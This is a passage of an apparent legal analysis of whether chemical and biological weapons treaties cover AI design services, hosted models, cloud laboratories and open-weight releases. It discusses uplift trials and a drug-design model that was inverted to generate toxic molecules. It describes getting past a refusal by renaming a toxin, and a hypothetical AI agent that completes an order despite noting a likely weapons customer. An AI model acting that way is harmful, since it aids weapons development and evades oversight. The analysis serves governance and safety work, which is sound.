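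The government had good practical reasons to rely on the statute. The treaty bound the United States but not the magazine, whereas the statute applied to everyone and allowed a court to stop publication. The statute also required only a reason to believe that the data would cause harm, so the government did not have to prove that Morland knew of a country that would use the data. The government dropped the case in September 1979, after a Madison newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the magazine published the article that November.

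The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged the two sides to settle, warned the court that other technologies might create the same conflict. It gave the example of recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different sources that was then only a few years old.

### The toxicity model

In March 2022 four researchers described an AI experiment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Two of them, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that used a model to design drug candidates. The model normally penalized molecules that it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect the BWC and the CWC, the company reversed that preference so that the model favored toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold,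 including the nerve agent VX, other known weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

The researchers made none of the molecules, so they did not test the predictions. They published an account of their work but withheld the list of candidates. They acknowledged that this was only a partial safeguard, because they could delete the designs but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by more than thirty countries, describes the change to the model as trivial.

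No government appears to have objected to the article, and Switzerland had encouraged the work. The conference's host was Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. One of the article's four authors worked there, and another, Lentzos, later analysed the patent dispute. If the article had been unlawful help, Switzerland might have had to answer for its own part. The case for calling it unlawful would have been weak, because the article was meant to warn governments and, without the list, gave a weapons programme an idea rather than a design.

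Publishing the list of predictions would have been harder to justify. Thousands of untested predictions might be of little use to an amateur, but an experienced programme could have tested the most promising ones. Leaving out the names did not reduce what the public learned about the danger. The American advisory board had at first recommended a similar compromise for the H5N1 research.

### Whether AI researchers can violate the treaties

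According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who study how AI could help develop weapons, or publish the results, "may risk inadvertently violating" national security laws or treaties such as the BWC and the CWC. The risk is said to be greatest for uplift studies done under real conditions, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others with, for example, only the internet. Researchers therefore often substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria or making an ordinary medicine.

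Taken literally, the statement about treaties is wrong for most researchers, because universities and companies can violate only the national laws that carry out the treaties. Even under those laws, "inadvertently" exaggerates the danger in countries that punish only knowing violations, though German law can punish gross carelessness.

The statement is more accurate for researchers who work for a government. When a public AI safety institute runs a study, the state is running it, so any breach would be the state's own. The most serious risk would come from the experiment rather than the publication. If volunteers in a government study made a real nerve agent to test whether a chatbot could guide them, the state would have produced a toxic chemical and would need to show that the purpose and quantity were permitted. Even for protective work, the most tightly controlled chemicals must be made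 at facilities the state has approved.

Researchers who help volunteers in a safety study would not normally breach the assistance ban, because the volunteers are not trying to obtain a weapon. This would change if the researchers learned that a volunteer had joined to acquire the skills for an attack.

The treaties restrict publishing a finished study's results much less than the report's warning suggests. A finding that a model doubled the volunteers' success rate reveals a danger without providing a method, though the model's best answers, with the volunteers' corrections, might provide one. The same international report repeats a finding that one AI model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The governments backing the report are not responsible for every sentence, but they would be unlikely to support it if they thought that publishing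 test scores was forbidden encouragement.

The warning may still discourage useful research. A company's lawyers could read it and cancel a study the treaties permit, which would leave governments with less evidence about what models can do. It would be more accurate to tell private researchers to check their national criminal and export laws, and governments to check the treaties before they run or commission a study.

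### What silence about the assistance ban proves

A state's silence counts as acceptance of a treaty interpretation only when the circumstances call for a reaction, and in most of these cases they did not. Other governments had no reason to accuse the United States of assisting anyone when a private magazine or a retired chemist published something. They would have had to complain that the American government had breached a separate duty to prevent such assistance. The patents, the Iraqi files and the declassified papers are better tests because a state published them itself. But the chemical file was online for only a few weeks, and many governments may never have known about it.

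A government that wants to stop a design from spreading may also have good reason to say nothing. A formal protest helps people find the material and suggests that it works. The State Department's instructions about the Novichok memoir fit this pattern, since diplomats who pretended not to know the book could hardly denounce it under the CWC. The government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* shows the risk of objecting publicly, because it helped make an obscure magazine's article famous and implied that Morland had got the science right. A legal adviser who believed that a publication breached the treaty might therefore still recommend silence.

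The record therefore cannot show that states have agreed to exempt publication from the assistance bans. But it counts against the broadest reading, under which a state would breach the bans by publishing anything it knew might help some unknown weapon-maker. States have run patent offices and opened their archives for decades, knowing that foreigners could read what they released. If governments had read the bans that broadly, at least some would probably have checked patents and old military papers for treaty breaches, or accused a rival of failing to do so. Russia came closest in 2022, but it argued that the drone was a weapon under development, not that the patent office had helped its readers.

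There is much less evidence about more dangerous publications. No state is known to have knowingly posted a complete, tested design for a biological or chemical weapon and kept it online after another state objected. If a state did this and a State Party formally accused it of breaching the assistance ban, the other parties would have a specific legal claim to respond to, and their silence would mean considerably more.

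## Design services, hosted models and remote laboratories

The bans on assistance in the BWC and CWC are easier to apply to services than to publication, although neither treaty mentions services or publication. A state institute that designs molecules to order has a customer and a specification, and usually has several weeks in which it can withdraw. A state that posts a design rarely knows who will read it, and can do little once someone has copied the file.

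A customer has to explain what they want, so the provider learns something about their purpose. The provider works on that customer's particular problem, which makes its help more likely than a general file to contribute significantly to a weapon. It also decides whether to help with each request and can refuse as soon as it has learned enough, whereas a publisher decides only once.

A government laboratory that runs such a service can breach the treaties directly, while a private firm answers only under national law.

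### A molecule designed to order

Suppose a buyer asks a state design institute for a compound that acts on the nervous system. Many medicines and pesticides do this, as do some chemical weapons. The institute knows the buyer's name and the specification, and has no reason to suspect a weapon. The buyer then rejects the first candidates because they are not poisonous enough to people.

That is a strange complaint from a drug company, but a defence laboratory might make it if it needed a hazardous compound to test a detector. When the institute asks, the buyer claims to work for a university department, but the department has never heard of them. The lie shows that the buyer is hiding something, which could be an illegal drug business or a plan to steal a competitor's idea. The institute may therefore suspect a crime, but it does not yet know that a chemical weapon is involved.

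The institute comes close to knowing that it is helping a weapons program when a compound meeting the specification would have hardly any use except as a weapon and the buyer has no credible protective purpose. If the institute stops asking questions at that point so that it can finish the job, it is probably wilfully blind. Delivering the next candidate would then breach the CWC, whatever the contract required, even if nobody ever made the compound, because the assistance ban covers development. Designs delivered earlier in good faith remain lawful, but answering a question about one of them would be new help.

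The result is less certain if the order is for a virus. BWC Article III omits "develop" and probably does not cover teaching private groups. The institute's legal position would therefore depend on who the buyer was and how close the design was to manufacture.

A private firm in the same position could face prosecution earlier in some countries than in others. If the firm carried on after learning that the university department had never heard of the buyer, and its design did promote weapons work, a German prosecutor might argue that it had already been grossly careless. An American prosecutor would have to prove that the firm acted knowingly.

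### A hosted model and a series of requests

The provider of a hosted model may know much less about its customers. Some vendors offer synthesis-planning tools with little or no check on who the user is, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. These tools work backwards from a molecule to suggest how to make it from simpler chemicals. Users can reach some of them through a website or a programming interface, without seeing the model or the data behind it. Others are built into company software or automated laboratories, and some are open-source programs that people run themselves, so no provider sees the requests.

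A state laboratory might host such a tool. Over a month, one user could ask for compounds similar to a known medicine, then for a way to make one of them from easily bought chemicals, and then for help with a step that failed. Thousands of chemists ask similar questions, so only someone who read the whole series of requests would notice that this user kept choosing the most poisonous candidate.

All of this is in the laboratory's log, but the state knows it only when a person whose conduct counts as the state's own reads enough to understand what the user is doing. If the laboratory's software flags the account but nobody reads the warning because two employees have ten thousand to check, the laboratory may be careless, but it does not know what the user is doing. The state is in a much worse position if a manager tells those employees to ignore the account because the customer pays well.

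General awareness that some user has bad intentions is no more likely to count as knowledge for a provider than for a publisher. But a provider can usually identify the user, so it will find it harder than a publisher to explain why it did not investigate after a credible warning.

The provider would not necessarily solve this problem by switching off the log. Many customers have good reasons to want their requests deleted. A drug company, for example, will not send unpublished molecules to a service that keeps copies. The provider can easily defend a deletion policy that has applied to everyone since the service opened, but a policy introduced a week after a warning about a particular account looks like an attempt to avoid evidence.

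Once a reviewer understands what a user's series of questions adds up to, the provider knowingly helps with every further answer. A single answer may be trivial, but a court would probably consider the answers together, because otherwise a provider could escape the ban by delivering its help in small pieces. This reasoning is weaker if the user divides the questions among several unconnected services. Each provider then sees and answers only some of the questions, and perhaps none of them knows enough or helps enough to be responsible.

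### A laboratory that makes and tests the result

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who may never visit it. They send instructions over the internet, and robots at the provider's site handle the materials and return the measurements. The OPCW working group cited a paper from the American research organisation RAND Corporation that identified 15 providers. Some sell subscriptions and others charge per use.

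The operator of a remote laboratory usually learns more than a designer or a model provider. It knows which materials went into the machine, what the robots did with them and how the product performed. A customer might identify a starting material only by a code number, but the laboratory has the sample and could analyse it. Test results can also reveal a purpose that the original instructions did not. For example, a customer who claims to be developing a medicine and then orders a large batch of the candidate most toxic to human cells has to explain why.

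The law also changes once there is a physical product. A state laboratory that makes a nerve agent for a customer has itself produced a toxic chemical, which the CWC allows only for permitted purposes and in suitable types and quantities. If the staff honestly believe they are making a small sample for medical research, they can reasonably argue that their own purpose is permitted, until they learn that the customer wants it for a prohibited purpose. The strictest controls on listed chemicals would apply whatever they believed.

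By then the laboratory may have the sample in its freezer. Shipping it would be a transfer of a chemical weapon, and keeping it indefinitely could breach the ban on retaining one. The laboratory should cancel the remaining runs, tell the national authorities and arrange for the sample's destruction. It could keep the sample for a time as evidence for the police, since law enforcement is a permitted purpose.

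For biological weapons, physical production largely removes two weaknesses of Article III. A state that builds a virus for a foreign weapons programme is helping with manufacture or acquisition, so it no longer matters that the article omits "develop". If the state ships the virus, the transfer ban applies to "any recipient whatsoever", including a private group. If the laboratory destroys the virus and sends only the measurements, the state may still have breached Article I by producing an agent with no peaceful justification.

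A private laboratory would face charges under national law for producing or handing over the weapon, as well as for helping its customer. Production and handover are generally easier to prove than giving advice alone, because investigators can seize the product and the machine's records.

Remote work can still make a weapons programme harder to notice. The OPCW group pointed out that the customer need not buy the chemicals or the equipment, so governments that watch such purchases see only part of the activity. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, worry that spreading biological work across a network of laboratories could "disperse, diffuse and thus veil illicit activities" that would stand out in one place. But an automated laboratory can keep a much fuller record than a chemist with a notebook. Whether this helps depends on how the operator designs the system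 and whether anyone compares records from different laboratories.

### The OPCW working group's report

The working group had 15 members from 14 States Parties, met during 2025 and agreed its findings by consensus. CBW Events dates the report to 3 March 2026. The report's central finding on misuse is that AI tools can reduce the time and expertise needed to plan the synthesis of a toxic chemical. Making such chemicals used to depend heavily on practical experience, as well as on access to materials and equipment.

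The group discussed three safeguards for synthesis-planning tools:

- Vendors could verify users' identity, and where appropriate their employer and purpose, before giving them access to advanced functions.
- Filters could detect and block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals.
- Developers could test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it.

The group took these ideas partly from research on biological design tools and described them as possible measures, so vendors have no new duty to adopt them. Each measure also has a weakness. A weapons programme can send its requests through a front company with genuine papers. A filter that looks for known agents may miss a new one. The group noted that thousands of chemicals similar to known agents might be as lethal but fall outside current controls. A test before release measures what the model can do but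 can't show who will use it.

The group's fourth recommendation is that the OPCW's secretariat keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI synthesis tools, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The secretariat would use the list to warn vendors about the risks and encourage safeguards. A warned vendor would know that its service is easy to misuse, but not that any particular customer is misusing it, so it would still lack the knowledge required by the assistance ban. The warning could still matter in a country that punishes carelessness, because the vendor could no longer claim that it was unaware of the danger.

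The sixth recommendation is a list of signs that someone may be misusing AI. The group proposed four initial signs: acquiring or making toxic or internationally controlled chemicals without a legitimate reason, unusual patterns of questions on synthesis platforms, anonymous access for sensitive questions, and rapid work on new precursors. The group also wanted the list to help authorities recognise accidental misuse.

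None of these signs proves much on its own. The group also recommended that the secretariat explore using AI to find new routes to known chemical weapons, particularly routes that rely on uncontrolled chemicals, so that the OPCW can prepare for them. If the secretariat bought this work from a commercial platform, its requests would look exactly like those of a weapons programme, and the vendor could tell them apart only by checking who was making them and why.

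The list is for national authorities, but most of the signs on it would appear in the records of private companies. The recommendation does not call for those companies to report them.

The group did not interpret Article I(1)(d) of the CWC, the assistance ban, in its sixteen recommendations or its chapter on synthesis tools and automated laboratories. It warned that remote and automated work "may challenge traditional approaches to Convention compliance", but in those parts it did not address when a state that provides such a service would be in breach. The group's task largely explains this. Its analysis was purely scientific and technical, and political questions were for the Director-General and the States Parties, according to *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a presentation by the Board's secretary and the group's vice-chair. The group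 also accepted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although it thought the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

The OPCW announced the report on 11 March 2026 and called it a landmark. The UK welcomed the Board's recommendations on emerging technologies in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, but welcoming technical advice does not commit a government to any reading of the assistance ban. The Director-General replies to some of the Board's reports in writing, as happened after the Board's April 2025 session (OPCW, 2025). Such a reply can guide the parties' discussions but is not an agreement between them.

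The OPCW has since issued guidelines on checking customers, but they are for chemical sellers. It launched them at the annual conference of States Parties, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). "KYC" stands for "know your customer", a term from banking. The guidelines are meant to help businesses spot suspicious purchases of chemicals that could go into weapons, illegal drugs or explosives.

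The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Review of the Indicative Guidelines* (2025) records that experts agreed on the guidelines' structure in Colombo in 2024. This was before the working group's mandate began, so the guidelines were not a response to the AI report. A firm that sells only designs can use the guidelines' method, but the drafters had sellers of chemicals in mind.

### Whether checks protect a provider or expose it

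A lawyer for a design service might worry that customer checks create evidence against the firm. If a customer's file contains a warning, the firm may have to explain it, whereas a firm that made no checks can say it knew nothing. State laboratories that test their models before publishing them have a similar worry about the results.

The worry is much weaker for a service, because knowing about a weapons project is not itself a breach. A provider is in breach if it knowingly helps the project, and it can stop when it discovers what the project is. Checks therefore mainly create legal risk for providers that read the warning and continue to help. When the OPCW launched its guidelines, its deputy head, Mekondjo Kaapanda-Girnus, said that checks help businesses "make informed decisions before chemicals are supplied", as Indian Chemical News reported. A design service can likewise decide whether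 to help before it sends each answer.

A provider that checked carefully and was deceived also has good evidence that it was neither careless nor wilfully blind. Many websites, however, ask users to tick a box confirming that they have peaceful intentions, which a weapons programme can easily do. The ticked box may help to show that the customer lied, but it is poor evidence that the provider made a serious effort to find out. Calling the university where a customer claims to work is much better evidence of that effort and takes only a few minutes.

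A refusal can count against a provider that later gives the same help. Suppose a hosted model refuses to help a customer improve a toxin, an employee reviews the exchange and agrees with the refusal, and the customer then gets the same answer by calling the toxin "compound B". If the employee sees the second request and lets it through, the first refusal is strong evidence that they understood what the customer was asking for. If nobody sees the second request, the refusal suggests instead that the provider tried to prevent misuse and its filter failed. A provider that refuses a customer and then accepts the same order from an obvious front company can't use that explanation.

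The assistance bans do not require a provider to report a customer it has refused, since a refusal gives no help. But when a state laboratory refuses a weapon-maker in the state's own territory, its government learns of a possible crime. The government cannot then let the customer go to a private competitor, because it has a separate duty to prevent private weapons work in its territory.

Refusing too many people also causes problems. A private firm can usually choose its customers, within the limits of its national law, but a state provider that turned away every scientist from certain countries would invite complaints that it was obstructing peaceful exchange under BWC Article X or CWC Article XI. The state provider could defend a refusal far more easily if it had asked about the particular project and received an evasive answer.

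### When an AI agent gives the help

All this assumes that an employee eventually looks at the request. An AI agent, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can make that step unnecessary. The OPCW working group noted that such systems can already coordinate design, evaluation and optimisation, and can pursue a broad goal over long periods by trying several approaches at once.

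If the agent belongs to the customer, it might open accounts with a dozen design services, give each a small part of the problem and combine their answers. The providers are still dealing with a person or an organisation, but an identity check is useful only if it identifies whoever controls the agent. For the assistance ban, the relevant question is what the provider knew about the controller's plans.

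The harder case is an agent that the provider runs. Suppose a state institute lets one accept orders, design molecules and send the results without human approval. The help is still the state's act because officials chose to offer the service and put the agent in charge of it, so the institute cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the software did the work. In the same way, a letter is the state's act even when a ministry's computer prints and posts it automatically.

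Knowledge is a much harder question, because legal tests for it have so far been applied to people. Suppose the agent writes in its working notes that a customer appears to be developing a chemical weapon, then completes the order, and nobody reads the notes until a year later. If an employee had written the same note, the state could hardly deny knowledge. One could argue that the state also knew in this case, because it had assigned the agent to assess customers and the agent had assessed this one correctly.

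The opposing argument is that an agent's notes are closer to an unread log than to an employee's belief. An agent may produce thousands of notes, many of them wrong, and treating each as the state's knowledge would make the state responsible for warnings that no person had a chance to consider. This is the safer reading under existing principles, but it has the drawback that a state could reduce its legal risk by removing employees who might have noticed a problem.

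Wilful blindness is a partial answer, since it can apply to the people who set up the service. They deliberately avoided knowledge if they had credible evidence that weapon-makers were using the service and arranged for the agent's warnings to reach nobody. If they had no such evidence and trusted the agent too much, they were careless, which is probably not enough to violate the assistance bans.

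Private companies raise the same problem under national law. Kiribati's statute, for example, attributes an employee's knowledge to the company, but if no employee knew, there is no knowledge to attribute. Prosecutors would then have to examine the managers' decision to run the service without supervision. That would help them most where gross carelessness is enough for liability.

A person's review of the agent's warnings may also come too late. If the agent finishes a design in twenty minutes and the reviewer doesn't read the warning until Monday, the customer already has the result, and the provider has lost much of the advantage that a service has over a publication. The provider can keep that advantage only if the agent has to pause after a serious warning until a person decides whether to continue. That person's knowledge would count as the state's, and if they approved the order despite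 clear evidence of a weapon, the use of an agent would make no legal difference.

Automated laboratories can also produce something dangerous that nobody ordered. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on the last result, so a customer may specify only a goal, such as a stronger painkiller. If the machine makes a highly poisonous compound on the way, the laboratory has not assisted a weapons programme, because the customer does not have one. The staff must still make sure that they can legally keep the compound. If the customer then asks for more of the poison instead of a painkiller, someone should review this as a new request before the robots start work.

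## Releasing open-weight models

A developer that posts a model's weights has no customers to check or orders to refuse, so the assistance bans are harder to apply to a release than to a design service. The kind of model also matters. A general language model answers questions on almost any subject, including chemistry and biology. A specialised design model works only with biological or chemical data and proposes new proteins, genetic sequences or molecules. A company or a state laboratory could release either kind.

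### Whose act it is and what the file contains

Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Chemical Weapons Convention binds a company that releases a model's weights. The company's government is responsible only for its own contribution, such as time on a public supercomputer, and for meeting its separate duty to prevent weapons work by private parties.

States release models too. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a general language model with open weights. Nothing suggests it is useful for weapons. If it were, there would be a good argument that Switzerland itself had released it, although an autonomous university is less clearly a state organ than a ministry is.

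Neither treaty lists anything like a file of weights, so the assistance ban matters more here than the transfer ban. A published paper gives every reader the same text, whereas a user can describe a failed experiment to a model and get advice about it, even years after the developer has moved on to other work. The legal question is how much that advice is likely to help.

### What the developer gives up

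Users can remove a released model's safeguards at little cost, according to *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. Some users weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for harmless work.

Because nobody can recall published weights, the developer's knowledge on the day of release matters most. A state laboratory could learn more beforehand by offering the model as a hosted service for a few months and reading the logs. If it found a weapons programme among the users, posting the weights afterwards would help people whose plans it knew. Finding nothing suspicious would be fair evidence that the laboratory didn't know of any such plans.

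A breach is also hard to prove, because the developer cannot see what users do. An accuser would need evidence, perhaps from a seized computer or a defector, that a weapons programme had used that particular model and that its answers had helped.

If a state knows that users can remove a model's refusals, it cannot fairly argue that the model will not answer dangerous questions. A court should therefore measure the help by what the model can do without the refusals. The refusals are still some evidence that the state did not want to help weapon-makers. A licence that forbids weapons use is similar evidence, even though weapons programmes will ignore it.

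### Trials with language models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best test of whether language models give practical help in the laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five without them.

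That result does not support a claim that mid-2025 models contributed significantly to novices' work, but too few people in either group succeeded to rule it out. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

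Trials of written plans have found larger effects. Anthropic's 2025 report on the safety tests of Claude Opus 4 describes an experiment in which novices had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans written with a version of the model that had no safeguards scored 63 percent on average, and plans written with only the internet scored 25 percent. Each group had fewer than a dozen people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

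*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Amazon study in which participants planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They had some scientific education but no completed degree in the relevant field, except in the nuclear part, which had no minimum education requirement. One group planned with a search engine, a second with a model, and a third with a search engine on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

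The specialists sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. Neither the BWC nor the CWC covers these unless they also qualify as biological or chemical weapons. A model can therefore give expert-level answers without measurably improving what people produce. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of any improvement between the first-day and second-day plans could have come from having another day.

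Gupta and colleagues contrast their work with an older trial by RAND, which assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That trial used models from the summer of 2023, so its result is of little use for judging a release today.

Evidence about plans is directly relevant to the CWC, which forbids help with development. For the BWC, the laboratory trial is more relevant, because Article III mentions only manufacture and acquisition. Neither kind of trial provides much evidence about a foreign army's weapons programme, whose staff would be trained scientists. The Amazon researchers deliberately excluded people with more than basic skills. Article III most clearly covers help to foreign governments, but the published trials mostly measure help to the people whose position under the BWC is most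 doubtful.

### Worst-case tests and filtered data

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how they trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biological tasks related to creating a threat, and let it browse the web. They compared its test scores with those of other models, but did not run tests with human participants.

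The altered copy did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold. It did slightly better in biology than existing open models. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

This is the right kind of test for an open release, because it measures the model after someone has removed the safeguards. A state laboratory with the same results could reasonably argue that its model made only a marginal difference. However, the test compares each model with existing open models, and each release raises that baseline. Ten developers could therefore add a great deal together without any one of them making a significant contribution.

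Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the missing material, even when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) about biological threats. But the models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the question or through a search tool.

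Filtering therefore weakens the claim that a model taught a novice something, but does much less to weaken the claim that it helped a weapons programme interpret its own papers, since the programme already has the knowledge. Filtering also leaves a written record of which subjects the developer thought dangerous. That record helps a state that filtered carefully, and would be awkward for one that prepared a filter but did not use it.

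Filtering training data may give weaker protection in biological design models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals and plants. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that further training could restore part of the missing ability. A state that relied on filtering would need to test whether the protection lasts through further training of its own model.

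### Specialised design models

The American company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a well-known family of protein models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*). The two larger versions are available only through the company's servers, which filter requests.

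Researchers who assessed ESM3 divided the path from a hostile intention to a biological attack into seven steps and judged that the model could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that this judgement was subjective, and they did not test it with users. They also cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. A list of steps that a tool might ease is some evidence that the tool is relevant to a weapon, but a court would need to know how much easier each step becomes and for whom.

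A specialist is likely to gain more from such a model than a novice, who may not know what to ask for or how to make the result. This matters for the BWC because a state weapons programme employs specialists. But the model's output is a design, and Article III does not mention development. That omission could protect the state that released the model, unless the design was for a toxin, which the CWC also covers.

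Open release is common among biological AI tools. Of the best-performing tools, 23 percent are rated as having a high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open, according to the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Only 3 percent of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. A high rating does not establish that a tool makes a significant contribution to any weapon.

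Governments may also have trouble controlling company releases through their AI laws. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. The act's strictest duties for models apply only to "general-purpose" ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, one criterion is whether a model generates language, which a protein model does not do, at least in the ordinary sense. EU governments that want to stop a dangerous biological release may therefore have to use criminal law or export controls.

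### Whether the help was available anyway

An open release adds less if similar models are already available. According to CFG, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. CFG says the gap had narrowed by mid-2025.

The trials also go out of date quickly because open models keep improving. A state can't assume that a weak result from 2025 holds for a newer, more capable model.

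A developer might argue that a weapons programme could have used another model anyway. This argument is stronger if the other model is also open. The provider of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and close the account, obstacles that users of open models do not face, so pointing to a closed model helps the developer only to the extent that those safeguards fail.

On that comparison, the order of release matters greatly. A state laboratory can point to an equally capable model that is already free to download, but not if its own model surpasses every other open one. It could then argue that a rival would probably have caught up within months, and that a few months might matter little to a weapons programme that takes years. But help that someone else might give later is not yet available, and if every leading developer could rely on the next one's release, none would ever count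 as contributing anything.

The gap between models' general benchmark scores is also a poor measure of how much they differ in a particular dangerous ability. A chemistry model might do badly on history questions and still be better than any other model at predicting toxicity. If a state laboratory trained an open model on unpublished results from its own defence research, it might offer help that no other open model could, however small the gap in general scores.

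### A small gain for many users

As an invented example, suppose 200 people or groups each try once to make a weapon, each with a 1 percent chance of success. If an open model raises each chance to 1.5 percent, the expected number of successes rises from two to three. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from about 87 percent to about 95 percent.

The model in this example helps each user only slightly, raising the chance of success from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. Yet across all users, the release causes one additional weapon on average, which could kill many people.

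A court that looked at one recipient might decide that adding half a percentage point to their chance of success was a minimal contribution, although an accuser could reply that the chance had risen by half. If one of the 200 recipients succeeded, the probability that the model had made the difference would be one third, because two of every three expected successes would have happened without it. It is therefore more likely than not that the recipient would have succeeded anyway. Help need not be essential to count as assistance, so this would not by itself defeat the accusation, but it would make a significant contribution hard to prove.

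A court that looked at all the recipients together would probably find the contribution significant. The CWC gives some support to that approach because it forbids helping "anyone", and a state that releases a model makes a single decision that affects all its users. But the ban covers helping anyone "to engage in" a prohibited activity, and the usual test is whether the help contributed significantly to that activity. Two hundred unconnected attempts are separate activities, so assessing each recipient separately fits the wording better. The collective approach makes more sense for a government deciding whether a release is safe.

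The average can also hide large differences. The same extra weapon would result if the model did nothing for 190 of the users and raised the other ten's chance of success from 1 to 11 percent. Each of those ten would receive a great deal of help, which could meet the individual test. A small average gain in a trial therefore does not prove that a model makes no significant contribution to anyone. Researchers would need to identify the people who benefit most, which is difficult when only a handful of participants succeed.

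Who those people are makes little difference under the CWC, but it matters under the BWC if all ten belong to private groups, because Article III's list of recipients leaves such groups out.

### Danger thresholds as evidence of knowledge

Many developers now write down in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release without further precautions. Gupta and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Under most of these policies, the developer assesses whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instructions, helps them reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and materially improves their chances compared with public tools.

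That is close to the legal question of whether help counts as a significant contribution. If a state laboratory adopted such a threshold, found that its model exceeded it and posted the weights anyway, it could hardly claim to have thought the help trivial. But its documents would not show that it knew of anyone trying to make a weapon.

Many real test results are less definite. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices making biological weapons, according to the international safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Such a company is aware of a risk but does not know that the model would provide such help. If it then released the weights, that awareness could still expose it to liability under a law that punishes recklessness or gross carelessness. It could not claim that precautions such as monitoring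 users made the open release safe, because they work only while the company hosts the model.

A result below the threshold is useful evidence for the developer, if the test was suitable. But most of these thresholds concern novices, and the Amazon study considered only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The CWC also covers help to experts and sets no minimum number of victims. A model could therefore pass its developer's test and still make a significant contribution to a prohibited activity.

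One developer's threshold also does not prove what another developer knew. CFG contrasts Anthropic, which treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk in 2025, with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons-related ability, so DeepSeek could not have learned from them that its model was equally dangerous, though it might have had a reason to test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the later version of CFG's report, still found no commonly adopted standards and large differences in safety practice between developers and countries.

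The table applies the elements to each release. It assumes that the developer has no evidence about a particular user.

| Model | Released by a company | Released by a state laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | Outside both treaty bans, and unlikely to break national law | Probably lawful, even if the laboratory expects some misuse |
| Specialised model with many medical uses | Outside both treaty bans, but risky in countries that punish recklessness or gross carelessness if tests found a danger | Probably lawful, though tests that found significant help would remove one of the state's main defences |
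| Specialised model with hardly any use except weapons | Outside both treaty bans, but the company's government may have to stop it | Probably a breach of the CWC if it helps significantly with a chemical or toxin weapon; a breach of the BWC is less certain unless the model helps with manufacture |

If there were convincing evidence that a weapons programme was waiting for the weights, and the model would help it significantly, every entry in the last column would change.

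### The case that some releases are covered

The case for a violation is strongest when a state laboratory trains a model to find more lethal toxic chemicals, confirms that its predictions are accurate and posts the weights. The CWC forbids helping "anyone" develop chemical weapons "in any way". The ICRC and the Krutzsch commentary both count know-how as assistance, and the ICRC reads the ban as applying even if no one completes a weapon. The laboratory would know from its tests what the model could do, and it could not name a peaceful use that required public release.

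A rule that exempted all public releases would also be easy to abuse. Suppose a state knows that an ally's weapons programme needs a particular model. Even if emailing the file to the ally would be a breach, the exemption would let the state post the same file on a public website and tell the ally where to find it.

The ICRC's and Krutzsch's interpretations support individual steps in the argument, but neither was about AI models, and a lawyer has to connect the steps. No government appears to have said that an open release would breach either treaty.

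### The case that none is covered

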